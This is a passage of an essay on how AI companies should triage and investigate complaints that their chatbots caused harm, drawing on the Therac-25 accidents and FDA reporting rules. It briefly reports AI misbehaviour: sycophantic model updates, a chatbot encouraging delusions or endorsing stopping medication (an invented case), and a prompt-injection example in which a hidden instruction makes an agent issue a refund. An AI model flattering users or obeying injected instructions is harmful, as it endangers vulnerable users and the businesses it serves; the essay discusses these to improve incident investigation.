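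Leaving a question off a complaint form can also make the record misleading. The Human Line Project's form for relatives did not ask about earlier diagnoses. About 9% of second-hand reports mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of first-hand reports, and the gap may be due more to the form than to differences between the people described.

The conversation is the most useful evidence and also the most private. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined did not explain what data was sent with feedback or who would see it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* is more specific. When a user clicks thumbs up or down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity before using it, and may train models on it. By comparison, it keeps chats for up to two years if its automatic systems flag them as breaking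 its rules. Removing the user's identity protects the user but may prevent staff from replying or noticing that the same person has written twice.

A harm complaint needs its own consent questions. Someone may be willing to let a safety team read a conversation about suicide but not want it used for training or sent to outside researchers, so the company should ask about each use separately. Anonymous complaints are harder to follow up, but a company should still accept them and tell people what it can't do without a way to contact them.

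### A sample record

The complaint below is invented. A woman without an account writes to the support chat of a company that makes an AI assistant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and receipt | C-0412, initial report; support chat, 9 March 2026, 18:40 |
| Complainant | User's sister; has given a phone number |
| Own words | "Can your app tell people to come off their tablets? My brother's stopped his and says it agreed with him. He hasn't slept since Thursday." |
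| Harm described | Stopped prescribed medicine; no sleep for four nights |
| Time of harm | 5 March 2026 (estimated) |
| Time of conversation | Unknown |
| Model version | Unknown to sister; staff to check logs |
| Settings | Unknown; sister thinks he uses voice mode |
| Conversation | Not supplied; staff asked for a hold on log deletion at 18:52 |
| Consent | Sister agrees to a call and to safety staff reading her message; nobody has asked the brother |
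| Other people at risk | His daughter, aged six, stays with him at weekends; other users unknown |
| Staff interpretation | K.M., 18:55: the assistant may have encouraged him to stop, or agreed after he had decided. I have not seen the conversation. |
| Passed to | Duty safety reviewer, 18:56; sister has the reference number |

A hurried agent could have answered the first sentence with a link to the company's policy on medical advice and closed the chat. Half of the details are missing, but the reviewer has enough to start. If the brother later shares the conversation, staff should add a dated follow-up under the same number and leave the first entry unchanged, even if his sister got the day wrong.

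## Deciding which complaints must be investigated

Record C-0412 contains a second-hand claim that a chatbot agreed with a man's decision to stop taking his medicine. A reviewer could ask whether the claim is plausible, and might doubt it because the chatbot may have done well in every test of its medical advice and people stop taking medicine for many reasons. Or the reviewer could ask how bad things would be if the claim were true, and investigate because the man hasn't slept for four nights and looks after a six-year-old at weekends.

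AECL in effect took the first approach. Its engineers judged reports of burns by a safety analysis that left out software errors, so the reports looked implausible. A company can avoid this mistake by using the severity of the alleged harm to decide whether to examine a complaint. It should consider plausibility only afterwards, when deciding how much further to investigate.

### Severity before plausibility

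The case for a plausibility test is that investigators have limited time. Many people who complain about a chatbot will be wrong about the cause, and investigating their reports takes engineers away from fixing confirmed faults.

But a plausibility test fails when the people applying it are wrong about their own product. On the figures worked out for Kennestone, an engineer who fully trusted AECL's analysis would have estimated a 2% chance that a first report was genuine, while one who allowed a 1% chance that the analysis was wrong would have estimated 34%.

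A first reading is also cheap. Suppose it takes 20 minutes and costs $30, and that finding a real fault prevents, on average, one more injury, which the company values at $300,000. The reading is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of uncovering a fault, and nobody can reliably tell from a three-line message whether the chance is that high. A full investigation costing $30,000 would need a 10% chance, so it makes sense to consider how plausible the complaint is before starting one.

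A complaint's severity has to include the harm the fault could cause next time, as well as any harm already reported. Tim Still may not have mentioned an injury when he asked AECL whether the beam could run without scanning, but the failure he described could kill someone. Leveson and Turner recommend that companies analyse "any hint of a problem that might lead to an accident", and Still had described a specific one.

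### How US rules treat complaints about medical devices

US medical-device law already works roughly this way. One set of rules covers how manufacturers handle complaints. Another, which grew out of the 1984 reporting rule, covers what they must tell the FDA.

A complaint doesn't have to mention an injury. SFDA, the Saudi medical regulator, gives the definition used in ISO 13485, an international quality standard that the US rules now incorporate. Under that definition, a complaint is any written, electronic or oral communication that "alleges deficiencies" in such things as a device's reliability, usability or safety. Health Canada's *Handling complaints about medical devices (GUI-0065)* uses the wording "alleges or implies", which would suit AI companies better. Still's question and the first sentence from the sister in C-0412 both implied that something was wrong without alleging anything.

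The US complaint rules changed on 2 February 2026, when the FDA replaced most of its own quality-system regulation with ISO 13485 and a few additions. The old regulation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) required a formally designated complaints unit, a written record of every oral complaint, and an evaluation of each complaint to decide whether to investigate. One of the additions, *Control of records* in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires manufacturers to keep records of how they reviewed, evaluated and investigated any complaint about a device's "possible failure" to meet its specifications, so a complainant doesn't have to prove a failure before the manufacturer looks for one.

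A manufacturer that decides not to investigate a complaint must write down why. When FDA officials issued the new regulation in 2024, they said they expect manufacturers to make a reasonable, good-faith effort to get the information they need, and that a manufacturer that can't get it must document its attempts. They also expect one unit to be responsible for coordinating all complaint handling. Under such a rule, someone at OpenAI would have had to record a reason for not reading the transcripts Allan Brooks offered, and would have found the decision hard to justify.

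Manufacturers must report to the FDA when information "reasonably suggests" that one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives them 30 calendar days to report after learning of such information from any source. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. They have to investigate each event and evaluate its cause, but they can't wait for proof of the cause before reporting.

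Other parts of the regulation keep the threshold low. The 2021 edition of the reporting rules requires only that the device "may have been a factor" in the injury. The 30 days start when any employee learns of the event, which would include a support agent. The deadline drops to five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. A report is not necessarily an admission of fault, and the manufacturer can still deny that its device was responsible.

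But AECL might still have avoided reporting. The rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, says a manufacturer need not report an event if it has information that would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgement to reasonably conclude that the device was not responsible. Biomedical engineers count as qualified. AECL could have kept on file the two pages of technical reasons it sent to Yakima and relied on them. The FDA could have disputed whether the conclusion was reasonable, but only after an inspector found and read the file. An AI company should therefore require a second person to agree before anyone closes a serious case.

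AECL could also have misused the exemption for similar complaints. Under the 2026 rule, a manufacturer can justify not investigating a complaint by recording that it has already investigated a similar one. AECL had investigated the Hamilton injury and repaired the Yakima machine before the first overdose at Yakima. But it had not found the cause of the Hamilton injury, and an injury after the repair was evidence that the repair had not worked. An earlier investigation should exempt a manufacturer from a new one only if it found the cause and the new harm happened before the fix.

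The device rules that refer to specifications are harder to apply to chatbots. A radiation machine has a prescribed dose to deliver, but nobody has specified how an assistant should behave over three weeks of conversation with a corporate recruiter. The reporting rules help a little, because they treat every claim on a device's label as a performance specification. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to professional help, so by analogy, a conversation in which it didn't would be a malfunction. Where a company has made no such claim, severe harm has to be reason enough to investigate.

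### The standard of suspicion for drugs

Drug companies face an even lower threshold when the public reports harm. The FDA's regulation on approved drugs, section 314.80, defines an adverse drug experience as any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". If the event is serious and the label does not mention it, the company must report it within 15 calendar days and promptly investigate. The duty remains even if the company's doctors believe another illness was responsible, whereas a qualified person's opinion can remove the duty for devices.

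The FDA requires more evidence in clinical trials of new drugs. Under section 312.32, the trial's sponsor sends an urgent safety report on a serious, unexpected event only if some evidence suggests the drug caused it. A single case can be enough if the event is rare and typical of drug reactions, such as severe liver injury. If the event is common among the trial's patients even without the drug, the sponsor usually has to show that it happened more often in the group taking the drug.

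A sponsor can do this because it has a comparison group and knows how many people took the drug. An AI company reading its complaints has no comparison group and doesn't know what share of injuries are reported to it. It is in much the same position as a drug company receiving reports from the public, so it should use the lower threshold.

AI companies should not copy the distinction that drug safety reporting makes between expected and unexpected harms. Drug companies can report a side effect less urgently if it is on the label, because doctors have already been warned about it. Chatbots have no comparable label. Even if a company already knows that its chatbot sometimes encourages delusions, it should promptly read a complaint about someone who is delusional now.

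### A triage table for AI harms

Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no standard system for classifying incidents and no widely adopted one for collecting near misses, which mature high-risk industries collect systematically. Companies therefore have to set their own categories and deadlines. Each deadline in the table below starts when the complaint arrives, even if support staff take a while to recognise it.

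| Alleged harm | First reading | Reader | Who may close the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Within 4 hours | Senior safety reviewer, with a doctor or other relevant expert | The head of safety and an expert from outside the product team, after a full investigation |
| Serious physical injury | Within 4 hours; 1 hour if the danger continues | Safety reviewer, with a doctor | The doctor and a second reviewer |
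| Psychological crisis | Within 1 hour | Reviewer with mental health training | A clinician and a second reviewer, who must read the conversation or record why they couldn't get it |
| Financial loss | Within 2 working days; the same day if the loss is growing | Reviewer who knows the product | The reviewer, plus a second reviewer if the loss threatens someone's home, business or health |
| Near miss | Within 2 working days; 4 hours if a repeat could kill | Safety engineer | The engineer and a second reviewer, once the failure is in the hazard log |

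These times are judgements, and a company with different products might reasonably choose others. They are much shorter than the FDA's 5-day and 30-day reporting deadlines because they cover only the first reading of a complaint. A company can't meet those deadlines if nobody has read the complaint.

A complaint about a psychological crisis has a shorter deadline than one about a death because the person in crisis may still be talking to the chatbot. Whoever reads a complaint about a death can no longer help the victim, but has to find out quickly whether the same thing could happen to someone else. Complaints about financial losses can usually wait a little longer, unless an AI agent is still making payments from somebody's account.

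If a complaint fits more than one row, the shortest deadline applies. According to C-0412, a man stopped taking prescribed medicine, which may lead to physical injury, and went four nights without sleep, which may be the start of a psychological crisis. Its deadline is therefore one hour. The support agent passed it on after 16 minutes, which leaves the reviewer 44 minutes.

Requiring a second person to approve the closure of a complaint has a precedent. eCFR's *What quality control operations are required for product complaints?*, which applies to dietary supplements, requires quality control staff to approve every decision about whether to investigate. If supplement companies can do this, AI companies can too. The second person should not be responsible for the product's growth. When the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, his team was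 poorly placed to decide that a complaint about the old model needed no further work.

Companies will also get some of the categories wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that governments set thresholds they can later adjust, and replace the measure itself if it stops serving its purpose. A company can revise its triage table in the same way, for instance by adding a row when it keeps receiving complaints that fit none of the existing ones.

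### Reasons that cannot close a case alone

AECL told the hospital in Yakima that the Therac-25 could not have caused the burn and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Companies can also point to a user's mistake or an earlier illness. Explanations like these may be true and are worth recording, but none should be enough to close a case.

When a company calls a reported event impossible, it means that its own analysis rules the event out, and the complaint may be the first sign that the analysis is wrong. It is better to propose another explanation, test it and drop it if it fails, as the Yakima staff did when they suspected a heating pad. AECL should have been as willing to give up its own theory.

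Calling an accident "user error" explains very little because, as Leveson and Turner point out, people can attach the label of human error to almost anything that contributes to an accident, apart from hardware wearing out. They also quote an FDA memorandum from February 1987 that describes another hazard in the Therac-25. If an operator typed the command to turn on the beam and then pressed the down arrow to edit the prescription, the machine read the keystroke as a carriage return and started the exposure. The operator had to use the backspace key or the left arrow instead. AECL had sent users a bulletin reminding them of the proper procedure. An operator who forgot it would have made a mistake, but a better design would have prevented the mistake from causing harm.

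The FDA's reporting rules list user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury. Guidance quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, lets a manufacturer leave an event unreported only if user error was the sole cause and no device-related death or serious injury occurred. Even then, the manufacturer should keep the supporting information.

Health Canada is similarly strict about what it calls abnormal use. If a manufacturer could foresee a misuse and warned against it, the misuse counts as abnormal only once the manufacturer has exhausted every other reasonable way of controlling the risk. An AI company can easily foresee that a suicidal user will claim to be writing a novel, so a warning in the terms of service isn't enough reason to dismiss a complaint that the chatbot responded as if that were true.

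A pre-existing condition may explain only part of the harm. The Hamilton patient died of her cancer, but the cancer did not destroy her hip. The condition may also have made the product dangerous to that person. A company that offers a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people knows that many of them are ill, lonely or very young, so it can't treat harm to them as unforeseeable.

"No other reports" is the weakest of these reasons, because the first report of any fault has no others like it. It may also be untrue, as it was when AECL wrote to Yakima. If staff close every complaint that appears to be the first of its kind, later ones will appear to be the first too. A careful search that finds nothing similar does make a common fault less likely, so the reviewer should record what they searched and when.

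A reviewer can close a case on stronger grounds, such as finding that the event did not happen or that a tested alternative explanation accounts for all of the harm. If the conversation took place on another company's product, the reviewer can also close the case, but should tell the complainant and, with permission, pass the complaint on. If the complainant has stopped answering and the logs are gone, the reviewer can close the case after recording the attempts to get more information and marking the cause as unknown, and should reopen it if anything similar arrives.

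### How many complaints someone has to read

A large AI company can't give every complaint 20 minutes of an expert's time. Suppose it receives 100,000 complaints a month, of which 100 allege severe harm, and uses an automatic classifier to find the severe ones. Suppose also that the classifier flags 95% of the severe complaints (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 98% of the others (its specificity).

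| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged for a reader | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |

At 20 minutes each, 2,093 complaints take about 698 hours to read. If a full-time reader manages 140 hours a month, five people could read them in a month. Reading all 100,000 in a month would take about 33,000 hours and nearly 240 people.

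But five readers could not meet the one-hour deadline. They could keep only one person on duty around the clock, and that person would be busy for 97% of the 720 hours in a 30-day month. If complaints arrived at random and the reader took them in order, the average wait would be about five hours, according to standard queueing theory. Keeping two readers on duty at all times would cut the average wait to a few minutes, but the company would need about ten people. It could save some money by putting the most urgent complaints first and having fewer readers on duty when few complaints arrive.

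Only about one flagged complaint in 22 would be severe. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts burden the people who check them. Someone who has just read 20 false alarms may skim the next complaint. The Therac-25's operators had learned to press "P" in much the same way. People who read complaints need breaks and varied work, and a supervisor should occasionally add a realistic test complaint to the queue to see whether they notice it.

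The severe complaints would also need work after the first reading. If each of the 95 took another ten hours, that would add 950 hours, more than the reading itself. The total is still modest for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and it grows only in proportion to the number of complaints.

The five severe complaints that the classifier misses are harder to deal with. The company could make the classifier more sensitive. At 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it would miss only one severe complaint but flag 5,094 complaints in all, which would take about 1,698 hours to read. Finding each of the four additional severe complaints would take 250 hours of reading. That may be worthwhile to find a report of a death, but there are better ways to use the first few hundred hours.

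Checking a random sample of 1,000 unflagged complaints would take 333 hours and have about a 5% chance of finding even one of the five severe complaints that the classifier missed. It would also be a poor way to expose a bad classifier. If the classifier caught only half of the severe complaints, the sample would still contain no severe complaint about 60% of the time. It is more useful to test the classifier on severe complaints that staff have already identified, including vague and badly spelled ones and those that start with a question.

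Another easy safeguard is to send any second message about the same problem straight to a person. Brooks wrote to OpenAI three times, and each message made it clearer that he was reporting psychological harm. If the classifier handles the second message too, it may misclassify it for the same reason it misclassified the first. People whose complaints it has missed will often write again, although those in the worst condition may not.

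### False, malicious and mass-produced complaints

Some complaints will be false, and a severity rule gives people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who wants a refund may learn that mentioning suicide gets a faster reply. But exaggerating only gets the complaint a first reading, and the company can decide about refunds separately. The device rules offer a sensible precedent, since a manufacturer need not report an event if it determines that the event did not happen, but it must keep its documentation. Under a similar rule, the company would have to establish that a complaint was false, and someone else could use the file to check its reasoning later.

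AI companies can often check a complaint quickly, which AECL had no comparable way to do. If the complainant identifies the account and the date, staff can see whether the conversation took place and whether it contains what the person described. But failing to find a conversation does not show that the complaint is false. The user may have deleted it or reached the model through another company's product, or the complaint may have come from a relative who got the details wrong.

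Malicious complaints may still contain useful information. A person who spends hours provoking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions and then claims to have been hurt may be lying about the injury. But if the chatbot did give the instructions, the company has a near miss to investigate, since someone else could get the same answer and act on it. The reviewer should record the injury as unsupported and open a separate case for the chatbot's answer.

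Mass-produced complaints could invalidate the workload calculation. If someone used a language model to write 10,000 false reports of severe harm, each worded differently, the classifier would flag 95% of them. That would add about 3,167 hours of reading in a month and make the 95 complaints that matter hard to find. Blocking identical text would not stop these reports.

The company can protect the staff who read complaints by asking for one thing they can check, such as an account, a conversation or a phone number that somebody answers. Complaints that include it go to the front of the queue. The others should wait, but staff shouldn't delete them, because an honest person may want to stay anonymous or may have nothing to show. During an attack, these people will wait longer than they should. The company can shorten the wait by hiring temporary readers and by slowing submissions from sources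 that have sent proven fakes.

Complaints that describe the same failure need only one investigation. The 2026 device rule allows this as long as the manufacturer records its justification, and the reporting rules let the manufacturer combine information from several sources about the same patient and event into one report. The company should still keep every complaint and check whether each describes a different victim or kind of harm. Fifty complaints with the same wording may come from fifty different people who used a support group's template.

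A sudden increase in complaints may also be genuine. In April 2025, large numbers of users complained about GPT-4o within days, and they were right. A manager who saw only the volume might have suspected a campaign. Before staff set aside a batch of complaints as fake, a second reviewer should read some of them in full, check whether the company has recently changed the model, and sign the decision.

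## Investigating a failure that cannot be reproduced

Engineers investigating a complaint usually start by trying to reproduce the failure. After Ray Cox's injury at Tyler, two AECL engineers spent a day trying to do this and never saw "Malfunction 54". Their tests showed only that the machine did not fail when used the way they used it. The operator had used it differently, and nobody yet knew that her typing speed mattered.

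### How Hager and Borger found the editing defect

Fritz Hager began his own search on Friday 11 April 1986, the day of the second Tyler accident, with the operator who had been at the console both times. According to Rose, they stayed after everyone else had left for the weekend. For hours they typed the prescription, moved the cursor up and changed "x" to "e", until the error message appeared. Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. The operator's speed came from long habit, so an engineer who typed carefully during a test would have unknowingly removed the fast typing that caused the failure.

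Hager then wrote out the procedure for others to follow. His statement, which Computing Cases publishes as *How to Produce a Malfunction 54 on a [AECL] Therac-25 Linear Accelerator*, starts with setting up the treatment room and gives every value to type, including a dose of 200 and a time of 0.8 minutes. It specifies where to move "rapidly" and where to press the up arrow "immediately". The reader should then see no reading for three or four seconds, a brief flash of the dose rate, and the malfunction message. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him that the steps had to be done quickly.

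Frank Borger, the physicist in Chicago, also failed at first. He had heard about the Tyler problem and tried to reproduce it on his Therac-20. Leveson and Turner write that he needed two months to find the link. His best clue was that fuses blew whenever new students arrived. He experimented with the students' ways of editing until he found the sequences that blew the fuses, then told the FDA, which notified other Therac-20 users. An experienced operator testing the machine properly would probably never have typed those sequences.

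Hager and Borger both copied what people did at the console, including their mistakes. Borger also treated a nuisance as evidence, even though it had never hurt anyone. But effort alone had not been enough for Tim Still, who failed to recreate Katie Yarborough's overdose at Kennestone, where he had no printout and no known sequence of keys to copy. Hager had a second accident, a specific error message to look for, and an operator who remembered exactly what she had typed.

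### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Anthropic had a similar difficulty in March 2026, though the complaints were about poor work rather than injuries. Users reported that Claude Code, its programming assistant, had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither its staff's use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems at first.

Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes. On 4 March it had reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default. On 26 March it made a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the quality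 of the code the model wrote.

The second change was hard to find for much the same reason as the Therac-25's editing defect, since a tester who never left a session idle for an hour could not trigger it. Two unrelated internal changes also hid it, one of them even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback or posted examples that others could reproduce, and promised that more of its staff would use the exact version customers had. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had told the company or one another that they felt "gaslit" by its responses.

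### Freezing the evidence

An AI company should preserve the evidence before anyone starts testing. The hospital at Yakima could not compare the slotted trays with the burn because it had thrown the trays away. AI companies may also delete logs before a complaint arrives. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) reported in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so a relative who waits a month to complain may be too late.

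Stopping the deletion of a conversation preserves only part of what investigators need. They should also save:

- **Logs:** everything that went into and came out of the model, including its written reasoning, tool results and the decisions of any safety filters, with times.
- **Model version:** the exact version, its random seed and other settings, and the type of hardware that ran it.
- **System prompt:** the full text in force at the time, including any instructions from the deployer.
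- **Memory:** a copy of what the system had stored about the user at that moment, since it may change the next day.
- **Tools:** their versions, permissions and state, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after an agent used it.
- **Change log:** what the company had recently altered, and who approved it.

Investigators should take particular care with an AI agent's memory. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes experiments with OpenClaw, an agent that keeps its memory in files. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file, depending on the context it had received. The researchers concluded that investigators need to find out what context the model had, and when. Sidhu and colleagues warn that existing memory systems for agents may not keep enough records to show this.

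The model's written reasoning can suggest where to look, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match how the model reached its answer. Investigators should therefore test any explanation they draw from it.

Privacy rules may keep engineers from seeing the evidence they need. After an earlier series of faults, in 2025, Anthropic said that its privacy controls had limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that this stopped engineers from examining the interactions they needed to find the bugs. These controls are worth keeping, but a company can ask the complainant for permission to read the relevant conversation, and can ask business customers whose data it does not store to keep their own copy.

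### Replaying the whole conversation

Engineers use "replay" to mean two things, which *NovaFabric* (2026) separates. Investigators can reconstruct a past run from a sealed record, using the model's stored answers, to establish what happened to a particular user. They can also give the recorded inputs to a live model repeatedly to learn how often it would fail the same way.

Investigators learn little from a single live run, because a language model's output is partly random. Engineers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models still vary at temperature zero because of rounding errors and the way providers batch requests. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 50 attempts, a single run will miss it 98% of the time. With 150 runs, investigators have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

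They also need to include the earlier messages. If someone asks a chatbot in a new conversation whether it is safe to stop taking prescribed medicine, it will probably give a sensible answer. It may answer differently after two hours of praising the user's intuition. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

Replaying a conversation from the beginning is awkward, though, because the user's second message responded to the chatbot's first answer and may no longer make sense if the chatbot now answers differently. Investigators can keep the original conversation fixed up to a certain point, generate the next answer many times, and then repeat this at other points. This preserves what the user saw. They can also have a person or another model play the user from the start, which can reveal how small differences build up, provided the substitute behaves enough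 like the user.

Shah offers a way to find the step that mattered when an AI agent does something harmful. In his example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund caused the harm, but the agent had already committed to it when it made the decision.

To find such a decision, the software keeps all the steps before a chosen one, makes the agent choose that step again, and lets it continue to the end. It repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes. An early, irrelevant step can look important in this test because everything after it also changes. Shah therefore looks for the last step where choosing again still clearly affects the outcome.

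He tested the method with simulated tools on small artificial cases whose causes he already knew, so it is uncertain how well it works on real incidents. Investigators should also use simulated tools, because a replay with real ones may issue another refund.

### Listing rival causes

Suppose the brother in record C-0412 agrees to share his conversation, and it shows that the assistant told him he knew his own body best. Before the investigators choose a reason for that answer to test, they should write down every plausible one, each with a result that would rule it out.

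| Possible cause | What would rule it out |
|---|---|
| A recent model update | The previous version gives the same answer just as often |
| The deployer's system prompt | Removing the prompt, or each line in turn, makes no difference |
| A stored memory, such as "prefers natural remedies" | The answer is just as common without the memory |
| Voice mode misheard him | The recording, if he kept one, matches the transcript |
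| A bad web page | The tool log shows that the assistant did not use the web |
| The length of the conversation | The answer is just as common when he asks at the start |

These tests examine why the assistant answered as it did. They cannot establish whether he would have stopped his medicine anyway, but the company can investigate and fix the cause of the answer without knowing that.

Complaints may have more than one cause. In Anthropic's 2025 case, three bugs overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different hardware. One of them affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at its worst hour. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company as saying that the reports "didn't point to any single cause". Investigators who find one cause should therefore check whether it explains the date, version and symptoms of each complaint, and keep looking if it does not.

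A failure may also occur only when several causes combine. If an answer becomes harmful only when a certain memory and a certain system prompt are both present, removing either prevents it, so each may look like the whole cause. OpenAI explained the sycophantic GPT-4o update in this way, in a statement quoted by Ezell and colleagues, saying that changes that had looked beneficial individually "may have played a part" when combined. Investigators should test suspected causes together as well as separately.

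The choice of tests matters too. Anthropic had spent several weeks testing its instruction to keep answers short and had seen no problem. During the investigation, it removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests. One of them showed a 3% drop in performance, so Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

The lead investigator should not have built the feature or approved its release. People who built it know which failures they meant to prevent, and may test those first. They also have a reason to prefer an outside cause, as AECL did when its engineers suggested an electrical problem at Tyler. But investigators still need the builders' knowledge. Hager found the key sequence without seeing the software, but AECL had to explain what the code did. For severe cases, Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies give outside investigators secure access to the same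 model version and running environment. Outside investigators could also help if the company's staff all share a mistaken assumption.

### How many clean runs are enough

If the harmful answer never reappears, investigators can use the rule that Eypasch and colleagues gave surgeons, known as the rule of three: n clean runs give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a failure with probability p on each run, the exact number of clean runs needed is:

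n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)

When p is small, this comes to about 3/p.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs needed | Cost at an assumed $0.50 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | About $15 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About $150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About $1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About $15,000 |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs. A company may reasonably decide to spend $15,000 on those runs for a complaint about a death but not for one about a rude answer. Even the largest test can't exclude all harm in a popular product. If people had a million similar conversations a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 10,000 would still produce nearly 100 failures a day.

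The calculation works only if the runs reproduce the conditions of the failure. If AECL's engineers had run 300 test treatments without a failure during their day at Tyler, they could have put the failure rate below about 1 in 100 for treatments like those. But if none involved fast editing, they would have learned nothing about the operator's treatments. Once Hager knew the conditions and had practised the fast typing, he could produce the failure at will. Similarly, if only 1% of a company's test sessions include an idle hour, 30,000 sessions contain 300 useful ones. If none of those 300 fails, the company can exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100 after an idle hour, but not 1 in 10,000.

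The runs also have to be independent. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed repeats its answers exactly, so 30,000 such replays count as one. A person or program then has to recognise any harmful answers. If an automatic grader misses half of them, the company needs twice as many runs, about 60,000.

One harmful answer among the 30,000 is enough to show that the system can do what the complainant described. If there are none, the company can state the limit it has established and the version and conditions it tested, but it can't call the event impossible.

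### Fixing an unproved cause

Investigators frustrated at not finding a cause may settle for the first one that could have produced the harm. AECL did this at Hamilton. Its engineers wired in the error they suspected and showed what a broken microswitch could do, but according to Leveson and Turner, they had found nothing wrong with the actual switch.

The repair was still worthwhile, because the microswitch could produce a dangerous signal. AECL's mistake was to treat the accident as explained when nobody had shown that the switch had produced such a signal that day. A suspected cause is convincing when introducing it produces the failure, removing it stops the failure, and it explains the details people reported. Fast editing met all three conditions at Tyler.

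A period without accidents after a repair can make a wrong diagnosis look right. The Hamilton machine had been in use for more than six months when it injured its patient. If such accidents happened at random about once every six months, an unrepaired machine would have a 61% chance of running three more months without one. By the rule of three, AECL would have needed about 18 months without an accident on one machine to be 95% confident that it had reduced the rate. The first Yakima patient was burned about three months after AECL repaired the machine there.

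A company can release a likely repair at once, without waiting for proof of the cause, as long as its records call the cause "suspected" and the investigation continues. The investigators should then test the repair against the original failure. In 1987 an FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test data appeared to show that its repair of the editing defect did not work. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and promised to repeat the test. The error might have gone unnoticed if nobody outside the company had read the data.

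David Judd, the physicist at Yakima, was more demanding. After engineers had installed all the new protections, he and an AECL representative tried to cause an accident, according to Rose. They fired the beam into hard plastic, disconnected the safety devices one by one, switched the cursor-up key back on and reloaded the old software. A new monitor that measured the radiation in each pulse still shut the machine down. An AI company can run a similar test by restoring the faulty model or prompt in a test environment, replaying the recorded conversation and checking whether a new safeguard stops it.

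A company can also keep the failure as a permanent test for later versions. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's exchanges with its model and tools. Developers can then replay some exchanges from the record while running the rest with new code. For six recorded failures, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed once the code had a safeguard. These trials used simulated model answers, so the results apply only to the software around a model. If the model itself caused the harm, the company still has to sample the model's answers again after each update.

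A confirmed defect may not be the only thing that needs fixing. In *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist blames two deaths on the software bugs, a badly designed interface, an error message that was hard to understand, and a machine that did not shut down for good when it detected a serious fault. Correcting only the editing defect would have left operators with the same unhelpful messages when the next fault appeared.

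### Keeping "cause unknown" open

The hospital at Yakima was right to record the first injury there as "cause unknown", because its staff had no evidence for any explanation. But once the injury had that label, the inquiry stopped until the machine burned someone else.

An AI company should use "cause unknown" to mean that the system may have contributed to the harm and nobody has yet confirmed this or ruled it out. The company should record it as an open status in the hazard log. A reviewer who has run out of evidence may close the complaint so that staff can stop working on it, but the log entry remains, and staff must count it when anyone asks whether there have been similar cases.

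The entry should list the causes the investigators tested, the results, and the causes they could not test. It also needs a named owner, the location of the preserved evidence, and a date for the next review. If the brother in C-0412 had deleted his conversation, the entry might note that 3,000 replays of his sister's description produced no harmful answer, that nobody could check his memory settings, and that staff will try again if he finds a copy.

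*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status page for the 2025 faults, is a useful precedent for treating repair and resolution as separate steps. On 12 September the company announced that it had found the causes and put repairs in place, but it marked the incident "Monitoring" and changed this to "Resolved" only five days later. Five days of monitoring may be enough for a fault that affects many requests an hour, but it is far too short for one that hurts a single person every few months.

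Open entries will accumulate and most will never produce a finding, so the company can review them less often as time passes. It can review one sooner when it receives a similar complaint, changes the relevant part of the system or gets a better testing tool. Anthropic had reason for such a review in 2026, when it gave two of its models the code change behind the idle-session bug, along with the surrounding code, and the newer model found the bug, which the older one missed. An owner can close an entry once investigators have confirmed a cause and tested the repair, or have shown that something else accounts for all of the harm. Withdrawing the model is not enough if its successor uses the same memory, tools or training data, just as the Therac-25 reused software from earlier machines.

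## Finding a pattern across separate complaints

An unexplained injury may make sense only when someone compares it with another. The six Therac-25 overdoses happened at four hospitals, and each hospital had seen only one when it first asked AECL for an explanation. Before the Tyler accidents, only AECL had heard about injuries from more than one of them. Leveson and Turner think the first three incidents should have made AECL and the regulators suspicious, though they add that this assumes everyone knew about all three.

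### How the hospital physicists linked the accidents

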